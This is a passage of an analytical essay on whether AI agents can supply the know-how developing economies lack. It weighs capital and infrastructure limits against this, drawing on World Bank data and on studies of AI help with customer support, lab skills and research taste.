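Hidalgo argues that raw materials do little to determine where industries settle, because "materials move much more easily than knowledge." Battery makers are in cities like Shenzhen and Seoul, although Chile has a lot of lithium and people there tend to think it should therefore make batteries. Nearby sand isn't why Silicon Valley specialised in transistors. If agents make some knowledge as easy to move as lithium, that knowledge may also do little to determine where industries settle.

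The argument is about competition between places, but a country can gain without outcompeting others. In the shirt example, world output doubles, and everyone who buys shirts benefits. A clinic that diagnoses malaria better is worth having even if every other clinic improves too. So universal access threatens strategies that rely on exports much more than it threatens health or schooling.

Access is also far from universal. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025) found a stark divide in the use of generative AI between low-income countries and the rest of the world. While that divide lasts, agents give an advantage mostly to places that were already ahead. Even equal access might favour those places, because they have more to combine agents with. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) reports that more complex activities tend to grow faster in more complex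 economies, both in international trade and in employment across American and Brazilian cities.

Who profits depends partly on whether agents become a cheap commodity or stay in the hands of a few sellers. Ricardo Hausmann's writing on AI is mostly about this. In a 2026 column, *The real question about the world's AI future*, he and the economist Andrés Velasco calculated what the share prices of eleven American technology firms imply. If investors are right, in a decade those firms will collect roughly $2.4 trillion more a year from abroad, about as much as all American goods exports today. Foreign buyers would have to earn those dollars even as the United States restricts imports. Hausmann and Velasco allow that the share prices may be a bubble.

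Hausmann has written less about whether AI could supply know-how. In his 2023 column *ChatGPT's lessons for economic development*, he dismisses the chatbot's advice on development as "reasonable, but mediocre", though newer models have long since surpassed the one he was judging. The rest of the column uses ChatGPT as an analogy. ChatGPT's developers trained it only to predict the next word, but to do that well it had to learn grammar, context and style. Hausmann argues that a government that concentrated on making its exports more varied and complex would similarly have to fix many other problems along the way.

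A distinction Hausmann drew in a 2025 interview is more useful here. He calls the things firms can buy consonants and the public goods governments provide vowels, and says every technology needs both (Moscatelli and Hamdan-Livramento, *Rethinking Innovation*, 2025). Electric cars, for instance, need charging stations and common standards as well as factories. By this definition an agent is a consonant, though Hausmann does not say so. It might help officials write a standard faster, but it cannot give the standard legal force.

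### Advanced chips in China

China has engineers, money, electricity and strong AI models of its own, so if agents could make up for missing know-how on their own, its chip industry would be a natural place to see it. Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, owns the chips in a large data centre at Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), an entry in the research group's data centre directory, estimates that the site had the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips in November 2026, up from 19,000 in June 2025. Epoch AI projects that it will reach 141,000 in early 2028.

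Huawei's difficulties in catching up with Nvidia show how one bottleneck replaces another. Its main constraint in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it, and expects the gap to shrink to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese factories produce more. But over the same two years it expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to widen from nearly three times to nine. Multiplying the two gaps suggests that Nvidia's overall lead will fall only from about 200-fold to about 100-fold.

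Export controls make this a poor test of agents. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips and memory to China and, with its allies, sales of the best chipmaking machines. A country would ordinarily buy these, so China's lack of them is weak evidence about its know-how. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The controls also limit how many agents China can run, since agents need chips. But the controls give Huawei a strong reason to learn, so if it caught up, agents would not deserve all the credit.

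Another problem is that Huawei designed the chips now at Horinger before agents could do much engineering. The case therefore supports the sceptics only on the narrow point that talent, money and good AI have not yet let China work around a shortage of machines and memory.

Software would be a fairer test, since agents are strongest there and export rules matter least. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and treats them as a second bottleneck. If agents can supply missing capabilities, those tools should improve much faster than the chips.

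### The shrinking list of missing letters

Optimists reply that the letters on offer change with every new model, as with the jump in OpenAI's reverse-engineering scores. Hidalgo thinks most company trials of AI fail for the same reason most web businesses failed in 1997, which is that many people try and others copy the few who succeed. He does not treat these early failures as proof against AI. Tadepalli, summarising Proenca's model, describes a later stage in which productive knowledge is built into machines such as self-driving tractors and warehouse robots. A country with enough money could then buy many of the letters that now take years of practice.

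Benzell and Brynjolfsson's model also supports the optimists in one respect. Average quality with *M* fail points is 1/(*M* + 1), so going from ten fail points to nine adds less than 0.01, going from two to one adds 0.17, and removing the last one adds 0.5. Agents that steadily acquired letters would therefore seem to do little for a long time and then a great deal, so small effects so far do not show that later ones will be small.

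Sceptics answer that the set of capabilities an economy needs keeps growing, because firms that find their old products easy will attempt harder ones, which will need capabilities that nobody has yet. They also argue that the last missing capabilities may be of a kind that no model can supply. At Yachay, Ecuador's failed city of knowledge, water still arrives by truck, according to AI Snacks. An agent could design a pipeline and fill in the permit applications, but somebody would still have to pay for the pipe and lay it.

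## The case that capital and infrastructure are the tighter limit

Yachay's pipeline would need money, pumps and a power line even if agents supplied every skill the town lacked. Several economists expect shortages of machines, electricity, credit, export markets and institutions to hold poor countries back more than a lack of know-how does.

How far know-how alone could raise output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. In an imaginary economy with two equally important inputs, capital and know-how, output starts at 1, and agents increase know-how while capital stays the same.

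| Know-how | Output if the elasticity is 1 | Output if the elasticity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| Grows 10 times | 3.16 | 1.82 |
| Grows 100 times | 10 | 1.98 |
| Grows without limit | No limit | 2 |

With an elasticity of 1, a hundredfold increase in know-how raises output tenfold. With an elasticity of 0.5, output can at most double, however good the agents become, and any further increase would require more capital.

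But the amount of capital can change. Better know-how makes each machine more profitable, which ought to attract investors. Anyone who thinks capital will be the limit has to explain why investment would not increase.

### A poverty trap

In his explanation, Proenca assumes that AI will transform the economy but does not predict when. Today a factory with twice the robots and the same staff does not make twice as much, because some tasks still need people. As machines take over those tasks, each extra machine adds more, and a country's growth comes to depend on how fast it can accumulate machines. "Whoever owns the robots gets rich," he writes. He then describes what he calls close to the worst case, in which poor countries accumulate very few machines.

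First, poor countries would find it harder to export. Since the Second World War, they have grown by selling goods that cheap labour made competitive, as Bangladesh did with garments. Robots in rich countries' factories would erode that advantage. Proenca stresses that exports, besides bringing in income, earn the dollars that pay for foreign equipment, expose firms to demanding buyers, and offer a bigger market than the one at home.

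This route was already narrowing before AI agents existed. AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* describes two decades of "premature deindustrialization", in which countries ran out of industrial opportunities sooner, and at lower incomes, than earlier developers had. Many governments, especially in Africa, turned to digital services instead, but those are now vulnerable too. The World Bank cites a large freelance platform where jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025, though it also cites studies suggesting that AI could increase outsourcing by making workers there more productive. Tadepalli doubts that domestic services could take over, because transport needs goods to carry and shops need goods to sell.

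Garment workers have more time than call-centre workers before automation threatens their jobs. Software can already answer a customer's call, but buying and powering a sewing robot would have to cost less than employing people who earn a few dollars a day. Proenca's argument about manufacturing therefore depends on how soon cheap, capable robots arrive.

His second problem is that capital would flow from poor countries to rich ones. If AI makes investment in frontier economies unusually profitable, they will absorb more of the world's savings, and interest rates will rise. Repaying a $100,000 loan for a machine over ten years costs about $13,000 a year at 5% interest and $17,700 at 12%, so the machine has to earn 37% more at the higher rate to be worth buying. Foreign firms would also build fewer plants in poor countries. Proenca points out that these firms bring know-how with them, so a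 shortage of capital would worsen the shortage of know-how.

Third, the first wave of AI automates knowledge work, which employs a smaller share of workers in poor countries. The United States has large finance, law, consulting and research sectors. Most people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo farm, and the country lacks roads, trucks and houses. Proenca argues that it would be very poor even with huge AI-powered law and consulting sectors. In an essay on AI and poorer countries, Björkegren reports that fewer than 10% of workers in low- and middle-income countries do skilled knowledge work, against 41% in high-income countries. He doubts that millions of data scientists would do much for smallholder farms, because other things hold farming back.

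Data on who uses AI support this. In *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, Fan and Nguyen (2026) estimated the labour costs that AI saves in each occupation, using the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks how people use Anthropic's models. In developing economies, virtually all the value came from a small professional group. The data cover only Anthropic's users up to February 2026 and may miss farmers who get advice through a text-message service. In the OECD paper *AI and the global productivity divide*, Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues also expect poorer countries to gain less because they have few knowledge-intensive services.

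Farmers can still benefit from AI through products, without using an agent themselves. Tadepalli notes that most crop research takes place in the United States and concerns American crops and conditions, because research for poor countries usually costs more than it is worth. If AI cuts the cost of breeding and testing new varieties, a farmer could benefit just by buying seed. *AI Meets Trade*, a working paper on the OECD and G20 economies, estimates that countries slow to adopt AI can also gain from cheaper imports that other countries make with it, but its estimates leave out the poorest countries.

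Proenca accepts that people in poor countries would get better medicines, education and entertainment, but he is worried about what those countries can produce. A country that invests too little falls behind in technology, produces less and so has less to invest the following year. In an earlier post for Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, he modelled how such delays in adoption would widen income gaps.

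### Buying the machines

Proenca argues that poor countries should own more of the machines. He rejects creating a national fund to buy shares in leading AI companies, leaving everything to the market, and sending workers abroad to earn money for their families. Instead, he wants governments to find out what stops firms from investing in technology and use policy to remove those obstacles. Investment would then improve firms' technology and raise incomes, which would pay for more investment. He calls this "AI-intensive bootstrapping".

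Tadepalli considers this the most optimistic growth strategy he has seen, because a country can import machines such as crop-spraying drones by ship, while educating a generation takes decades. To pay for the machines, the country would have to borrow abroad or use its citizens' savings. East Asian governments used savings through "financial repression", holding interest on them very low so that firms could borrow cheaply.

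Both ways of paying are difficult. Tadepalli himself warns that AI investment may raise interest rates enough to push heavily indebted governments into default, so borrowing would become more expensive just when the strategy requires it. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* argues that public debt is already high in much of the developing world, leaving little room for costly industrial policies. The think tank recommends improving governance and business conditions so that firms can put AI to use themselves.

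Using citizens' savings avoids foreign debt, but it takes income from savers and gives it to the owners of firms. East Asia's new factories at least hired many workers, who shared in the gains through wages. A warehouse full of robots employs few people, so Tadepalli expects redistribution to become the most important political question in developing countries. He worries that governments may not redistribute if they no longer need their citizens' labour.

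The loss of exports also creates a problem that neither writer discusses. A government that directs cheap credit to firms needs to know which ones use it well, and sales to demanding foreign buyers are one of the few signs that are hard to fake. If automation closes those markets, officials will have to judge firms without that evidence.

Besides the money to buy it, a self-driving tractor requires fuel or power, spare parts, a mechanic and a road to the field. Proenca's method could uncover such gaps, since it starts from whatever is stopping a particular firm. But the more often firms turn out to lack a mechanic, the more his remedy looks like the complexity school's.

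### Who gets the computing power

In *Will AI Growth Reach the Developing World?*, a paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Björkegren, Lagakos and VanVuren (2026) question the assumption made so far that a poor country can have agents cheaply if it can find a use for them. Serrichio (2026), in *Inteligencia Artificial*, an article for the Argentine news site Infobae, describes two main obstacles that they identify. Many countries lack the human, institutional and material capabilities to use AI well. Rich countries may also absorb most of the available AI services, which would raise the relative price and shut poorer economies out.

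The second obstacle is that every running copy of a model occupies chips, and a chip working for a bank in New York cannot work for a clinic in Chad at the same time. Suppose an hour of an agent's work adds $50 to the output of an American firm and $5 to that of a Kenyan one. At $1 an hour, both firms buy. If American demand pushes the price to $8, only the American firm buys, even though the agent is just as capable and the Kenyan firm knows how to use it.

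Prices have mostly fallen so far. According to the World Bank, in 2022 the smallest model about as capable as the first ChatGPT had 540 billion parameters, the internal numbers that store what a model has learned. By 2024 the smallest such model had 3.8 billion, and the price of the same output had dropped from about $20 to a few cents. So a farmer who needs today's level of advice will probably be able to afford it even if rich countries buy most of the world's computing power. But a firm that competes with American rivals needs agents about as good as theirs, so the bidding for computing power could matter a great deal to it.

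Björkegren and colleagues also cite a World Bank comparison from the age of electricity. Between 1870 and 1990, output per person rose by about 775% in the United States and by only 60% in economies such as Chad and Ethiopia. The ratio between their incomes grew about five and a half times. These countries also differed in colonial rule, war and much else, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of electricity. It does show that a century of useful inventions elsewhere was not enough to make the poorer countries rich.

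### What the World Bank found

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* is the most detailed attempt to measure these shortages. It divides the problem into what AI can do, who controls it and which complements it needs. The basic complements are often missing. In sub-Saharan Africa in 2024, 32% of rural schools had no regular electricity and 68% had no consistent internet access, while 89% of ten-year-olds could not read and understand a simple text. About 2.2 billion people worldwide are still offline.

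Access to AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies did. Steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40, and computers and the internet 20. Middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. But in April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. These shares exclude people who are offline, so the gap between whole populations was wider.

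The World Bank also surveyed firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, Thailand and the United States. On average, about a fifth of small firms in the six developing countries used AI chatbots, compared with a quarter in the United States. The difference is small, but the survey covers only registered firms with at least five employees, and in low-income and lower-middle-income countries more than half of all workers are self-employed.

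Within those countries, firms with better management, a record of innovation, better access to markets and more productive workers were much more likely to adopt AI. This could mean that good management helps firms use AI, or only that good managers try new things sooner. Firms that had not adopted or scaled up AI most often cited a lack of information, which is a shortage of know-how, and a lack of finance, which is a shortage of capital. The survey therefore gives some support to both sides of the argument.

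IANS's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies by accelerating growth* (2026), an Indian news agency's account, gives the report's most quoted estimate, that AI could meaningfully boost productivity in 16.2% of jobs in developing economies, close to the 18.7% in high-income ones. The World Bank's own text more cautiously describes these jobs as "amenable" to help from AI. The estimate is based on the tasks that make up each job, and does not measure how much more a worker would produce or whether the worker has a power supply.

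| Jobs that generative AI could | Developing countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Automate | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Make more productive | 16.2% | 18.7% |
| Neither | 79.3% | 67.1% |

About four-fifths of jobs in developing countries therefore fall outside both groups, which supports Proenca's claim about the first wave. But developing countries differ from high-income countries mostly in the share of jobs that AI could replace. The share it could improve is almost the same in both.

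The growth projections show a bigger gap. In the World Bank's most optimistic scenario, AI raises potential growth in the 2020s from 1.2% to 3.6% a year in advanced economies, and from 4.1% to 4.9% in developing countries. Developing countries would then catch up more slowly, with their output taking about 56 years to double relative to that of advanced economies, instead of about 25 at the lower rates. Under current trends, the World Bank attributes about two-thirds of the difference in productivity gains to wider adoption in advanced economies, so poorer countries could close much of that difference by adopting AI faster.

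Its main proposal for doing so is "small AI", meaning tools that work where power, connections and devices are scarce. Some run on a phone without an internet connection, while others connect a basic phone to a large model in a data centre. Nuru, a phone app that can work offline, was better than agricultural extension officers at diagnosing diseased leaves. A cough-screening tool in India correctly flagged nine in ten people for a tuberculosis test.

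Small AI deals with missing infrastructure by needing less of it. This works for advice and diagnosis, where specialist judgment was the scarce input and the user can act on the answer. It does less for a factory, which uses the same electricity however small the model is. It also doesn't help a patient who tests positive if the clinic has no drugs.

AI tools also fail in places they were not built for. One system that screened for diabetic eye disease rejected more than 20% of the photographs nurses took because the lighting in their clinics differed from that in its training images. The clinics had cameras, nurses and a model with a specialist's skill, but they lacked suitable lighting.

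### Money or know-how

Much of this fits with Hausmann and Hidalgo's view, since their school counts machinery and institutions as capabilities. Hausmann compares capabilities to letters, and his vowels are the public goods that the World Bank finds missing. If a power grid counts as a letter, then the claim that infrastructure limits poor countries is a claim about which letters they lack. The two views differ on how much money can fix quickly. If capital is the tighter limit, a country with enough finance could buy most of what it needs within a few years, but if know-how is, the country could buy a power station and would still have to wait for a team that can run it.

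Robert Lucas, an American economist, worked out in 1990 what a pure shortage of capital would imply. Suppose two countries differ only in how much capital each worker has. In the Cobb-Douglas function, an extra machine then earns more in the poor country than in the rich one by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{y_{rich}}{y_{poor}}\right)^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$$

where *y* is output per person and *α* is the share of income that goes to owners of capital. Lucas put American output per person at 15 times India's and *α* at 0.4. The exponent is then 1.5, and a machine in India should have earned about 58 times as much as one in the United States. Investors would have sent nearly all their money to India. Since they did not, something else must make machines in poor countries less productive, or riskier to own.

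Lucas's argument also bears on Proenca's, although Proenca does not discuss it. If future machines carry their own know-how, a robot tractor should plough as well in the Congo as in Kansas, and should earn more where tractors are scarce. Investors would have good reason to send it to the Congo, even at high interest rates. For capital to flow from poor countries to rich ones instead, something must reduce the tractor's earnings in the Congo, such as bad roads, missing spare parts or courts that do not enforce contracts, all of which are missing capabilities in the school's sense. Proenca could reply that robots will be scarce at first and frontier firms will outbid others for them, which would be a shortage of capital itself.

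*Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026) models whether energy-rich developing countries could use their cheap electricity to run data centres and sell computing power abroad. Hardware makes up most of the cost and sells at world prices, so production costs across 85 countries differ by only 12% to 20%. Modest problems with regulation, finance or trust are enough to cancel the advantage of cheap power. Lokshin concludes that the binding constraint is institutional credibility, which includes enforceable data rules, stable regulation and reliable power contracts. His result depends on how large he assumed those problems to be.

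The study of Yugoslav refugees compared industries within the same countries, so it would not reveal a shortage of power or credit that affected every industry equally. It is good evidence that know-how influences which industries grow, but it cannot show whether know-how or capital limits the economy as a whole.

Comparing towns in one country could help show whether know-how or capital and infrastructure is the tighter limit. Some towns would get agents, some would get reliable power and credit, and some would get both. No source proposes this test, but the two views imply different results.

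| Tighter limit | Agents alone | Power and credit alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know-how | Large gain | Small gain | Little more than agents alone |
| Capital and infrastructure | Small gain | Large gain | Little more than power and credit alone |
| Each indispensable, as in the complexity school's formula | Small gain | Small gain | Large gain |

Saudi Arabia and Kuwait have had money for power stations, ports and roads for half a century, yet oil still dominates their exports. This suggests that capital alone does not produce a varied economy. But oil income also pushes up wages and the value of the currency, which makes other exports uncompetitive even where people know how to produce them, an effect economists call Dutch disease. These countries also hire many foreign experts, so they may have more know-how than their exports suggest.

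Agents make it possible to test these explanations against each other. If the problem was missing know-how and agents can supply it, firms in oil-exporting countries should start exporting a wider range of goods within a few years, without any increase in investment. If the problem was high costs, agents should help mainly in work where they replace expensive staff, and exports that depend on manual labour should stay as scarce as before. If neither happens, agents may be unable to supply the know-how that matters, or the obstacle may be something else. Rethink Priorities' *What do increasing AI capabilities mean for global health and development* discusses two other possible obstacles, a harsh climate and elites who profit from keeping the economy as it is.

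## Can AI systems learn and pass on tacit skill?

Agents can fill a gap in know-how only if models can learn what skilled people do but cannot explain. Some development economists doubt that they can. *Why gen AI can't fully replace us (for now)*, a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, describes generative AI as a large predictive system fitted to past documents and argues that experts would have to put their tacit knowledge into words before AI could learn it. The Inter-American Development Bank suggests more cautiously that AI may be worse at reproducing practical judgment than at spreading codified knowledge.

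The Brookings evidence comes from programmes that help people find work, such as training courses and wage subsidies. A review of 102 randomised trials, with 668 estimated effects, found no clear effect on average, but the results varied enormously. Differences in design and setting explained about 30% of the variation. The commentary suggests that the experience of the people running the programmes may explain part of the other 70%, but that share also includes chance, poor measurement and everything else the reviewers did not record. Even if experience explained all of it, that would not show that a machine cannot acquire the same experience. The commentary also quotes a ChatGPT response stating that it cannot acquire tacit knowledge as people do. Chatbots learn such statements from text, so the quotation is poor evidence either way.

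The Brookings argument also leaves out records of people at work, such as chat transcripts. A model can learn a skill from these records even if nobody has explained it. How much they help depends on the kind of tacit knowledge. The table below adapts Harry Collins's classification, and its last column is an inference.

| Kind of tacit knowledge | Example | What an AI system would need |
|---|---|---|
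| Unwritten but recordable | Calming an angry customer in a chat | Records of many attempts and how they turned out |
| Bodily | Feeling when a bolt is tight enough | Measurements of movement and force, and a robot or person to do the work |
| Local | Knowing which supplier's dye fades | Regular information from the place itself |
| Held by a team | Knowing whom to ask when a machine jams | Records of how the team works, and a role in it |

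### Learning from the best workers' chats

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer support, a skill that can be recorded, in *Generative AI at Work* (2025). A company that sells business software gave its support staff, most of them in the Philippines, an AI tool that read their chats and suggested replies, which they could use, change or ignore. The company introduced the tool in stages, so the researchers could compare people who had it with people still waiting for it. The first version of the study covered 5,179 workers, according to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a literature review. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the average gain as about 14% more issues resolved per hour, and the published version of the study gives 15%.

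The newest and least skilled workers gained about a third, while the best hardly gained at all. Workers with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as workers with more than six months' experience who didn't. The tool's developers took a language model of the GPT-3 generation, which predates ChatGPT, and trained it on the company's past chats. Labels showed which chats had ended well and which came from top performers, so the top performers didn't have to explain how they worked.

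The pattern of gains fits the idea that the tool passed on the best workers' methods, but it would also appear if the tool had only saved beginners from looking things up. The wording of the chats is better evidence, because weaker workers' messages became more like those of the strongest after the tool arrived. During software outages, people who had used the tool for some time still worked faster than they had before they got it, so they had probably learned something from it.

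*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a paper on a customer service experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, reasonably treats this evidence as consistent with the spread of good practice. Researchers can see that people's wording became more alike, but they cannot see a method pass from one person to another. The paper also notes that Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found little average change in customer satisfaction or in the share of problems resolved, so the main gain was in speed. The most skilled workers' service quality fell slightly. At Alibaba, too, there were signs that the AI disrupted how top performers worked.

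Customer support by chat is an unusually favourable case for learning tacit skill, because the whole job takes place in text and the company can see how each conversation ended. The company also already employed skilled workers for the model to learn from. A firm without them would need a model trained on another firm's chats, and the study did not test how well a model transfers between firms. The model helped most with moderately rare problems, which workers had seldom met but which appeared often enough in the training data. The best workers supplied the examples but gained almost nothing from the tool, which fits Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's prediction that people lose bargaining power when a company can own what they know.

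Some farm work leaves a similar record. The phone app Nuru diagnoses leaf diseases from photographs, which capture much of what an agricultural officer would see but do not show how to prune the plant afterwards.

### Skill in the hands

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of its kind on whether AI helps beginners acquire laboratory skills, including skills that could be misused. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. Both groups could search the internet and watch videos, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone worked without a teacher for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

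The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. AI may have helped with one of the tasks, growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with it and 55.3% without it. That gap narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, but the gap among people who attended at least 35 sessions met it (79.7% against 62.5%). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on this task.

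These results resemble the complexity school's formula, in which chances of success multiply. More people may have got through one task, but hardly anyone finished all three, because the other two remained very hard. The AI group did get further. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and at 21 of them a larger share of the AI group had got through.

The trial was too small to show that AI did not help. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few did, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with no benefit or a substantial one, but AI probably did not triple the chance of success.

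Beginners gained much more on biology problems that they could solve at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The two studies differed in tasks, participants and conditions, so comparing their results doesn't show how much of the gain is lost in moving from computer to lab bench. But the results suggest that scores on written tests overstate how much a model can help a beginner work with lab equipment.

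Hong and colleagues give some reasons. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because seeing someone do a task teaches more than reading about it. The models often gave wrong technical answers for one of the harder tasks. The AI group asked for materials sooner than the internet group but was right about as often. Beginners may not notice a wrong answer or know what to ask next, which is again the problem of absorptive capacity. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, AI users came to think the models had helped them less, while the internet group became surer that AI would have helped.

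Another result counts against the complexity school. Experts had expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge that people usually learn from a mentor. More than half of the internet group managed it with no mentor and no AI. They had a fully equipped laboratory, up to 156 paid hours and unlimited attempts, which few people starting a business in a poor country would have. Still, people can evidently use videos and practice to learn some skills that seem to require a mentor.

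AI companies have since replaced the models in the trial several times. Participants began in June 2025 with models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 arrived in August, in the second half of the trial. A current model would probably make fewer technical mistakes, which could help a good deal on the task where wrong answers were common, but it would not make anyone's hands steadier.

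How people used the models may matter as much as which models they had. Participants in the trial had a laptop and a phone, and had to stop, take a picture and ask. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image. In Davidson and Hadshar's scenario of AI-directed labour, the system monitors the work continuously and alerts the worker to mistakes. Only continuous monitoring resembles a master watching an apprentice, and the trial did not test it.

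Robots could copy bodily skill without a human learner. In imitation learning, a person steers a robot's arms through a task many times while the machine records its camera images, movements and grip. A model then learns which movements to make in response to which images. The recordings capture how hard the hand squeezes, which a film does not show. Nobody has to put the skill into words, so the Brookings objection does not apply here either.

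The recordings are expensive, though, because someone has to make them task by task. The internet holds vast amounts of text that people wrote for other purposes, but very few recordings of force and grip. Robots also have different bodies from ours, so a seamstress's way of holding cloth may not suit a metal gripper. How soon a robot can sew in Dhaka depends mostly on the price of the recordings and the machines, not on whether sewing workers can put their skill into words.

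### Choosing the next experiment

Experienced researchers, engineers and managers often know which idea to try next without being able to state a rule for choosing it. Researchers call this taste. It matters for diffusion because a firm adapting a foreign method to local conditions has to run trials, and each trial costs money. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures one part of taste, the ability to choose experiments and interpret their results.

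The test used eight problems in AI research, such as selecting training data or predicting people's preferences. The researcher, either a person or the model under test, could only describe experiments in words. A separate coding agent, the same one for every researcher, ran them on a single AI chip and reported the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of chip time. This setup separates skill at choosing experiments from the ability to program them.

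Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt served as the baseline. A model's score, the compute multiplier, is the chip time the expert needed to reach a result divided by the chip time the model needed to match it. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model 20, the multiplier is 2.

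Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37. At 2.3, it would take a little over 17 hours to match what the best expert did in 40. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, while an expert's cost $9,123, including pay. Scores also rose quickly between models. On the half of the problems where Jaffe and Sherburn ran an extra experiment, Claude Opus 4.5, which was already newer than any model in the laboratory trial, scored 0.14, and its successor, Opus 5.0, scored 1.12.

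The experts were still better than Claude Fable 5.1 at telling a real improvement from a lucky one. The strongest of them first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any gain smaller than that variation. The model rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real.

The models also relied on known methods. In Jaffe and Sherburn's labelling, none of 540 final submissions from the models had an essential part that was new to the literature, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. About 72% of the experts' entries combined existing methods, 20% tuned a standard one and 8% altered one. So the test shows that models can match experts at skilled recombination, but it provides little evidence about invention. Catch-up growth mostly requires recombination, since the methods already exist somewhere.

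No source tests whether this efficiency carries over to a workshop. If it does, an agent could choose which baths the owner of the dye works should try, and she might need 17 trial batches where an expert would need 40. This would require a machine that could show within an hour whether a sample would fade, because Jaffe and Sherburn designed their problems so that scoring usually took less than ten minutes.

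They also withheld the scoring method on half of the problems. Both models' scores fell by more than half, from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for Opus 4.5. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance. The comparison with experts is also unfair to the models, because the experts' results came from the version that included the scoring method.

### Judging proposals without results

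Models do much worse when they have to match experts' opinions and nobody checks the outcome. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI-written proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their scores in pairs and then revised them. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other.

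Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The models' scores agreed 41% to 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Claude Fable 5 did best, but was only narrowly better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, so small differences mean little.

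Within a few months, researchers found that models were better than experts at choosing experiments but hardly better than chance at choosing between proposals. Several explanations are possible, and more than one may be right.

TasteVal counts a choice as good if it produces a better result, while TASTE counts it as good if researchers prefer it. Nobody carried out the TASTE proposals to see which worked, and a model that disagreed with the researchers would lose marks even if it was right. Before discussion, and without filtering for confidence, researchers agreed with each other's preferences only 53% of the time. The 77% applies to cases that the filters picked out as clear.

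Some of the models' failure looks like a misunderstanding of the task. Each proposal answered a motivating question, and both the researchers and the models had instructions not to dwell on how well it did so. The models favoured the closer answer anyway. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. Given its overall score of 60%, it must have agreed on only about a quarter of the other 18, in which both proposals answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models improved by 17 percentage points on those pairs. A model can probably learn to avoid this mistake, and Baig and colleagues think that future models could close the gap with people.

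A deeper explanation is feedback. In TasteVal the model sees a result after each experiment and can adjust, whereas in TASTE it must judge after one look. The same difference affects training. Developers can have a model attempt millions of problems with checkable answers and reward it when it succeeds, but they can't do this for predicting which research programme will matter in ten years. If this is right, models will keep getting better at judgments that can be checked quickly and improve more slowly at the rest. TasteVal scores drop without a scoring method, which weakly supports this explanation.

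The tests also cover different decisions. TasteVal gives the model a problem and asks how to solve it, and Jaffe and Sherburn say they do not measure the choice of problem. TASTE is closer to that choice. Two other studies also found that models handle some research decisions better than others. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) report that the newest models designed studies better than the published work of a leading political scientist but mostly failed to pick better questions. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models got the broad directions right but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This comparison has the same weakness as TASTE's, because an idea better than anything researchers published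 would count as a miss.

This partly supports Hidalgo's view that AI does not choose directions. Choosing an industry for a region resembles choosing a research question, while deciding how hot to run a furnace resembles the tasks in TasteVal. A poor region has many decisions of the second kind to make, and agents may already make them better than any adviser it could afford.

### Knowledge that belongs to a place or a team

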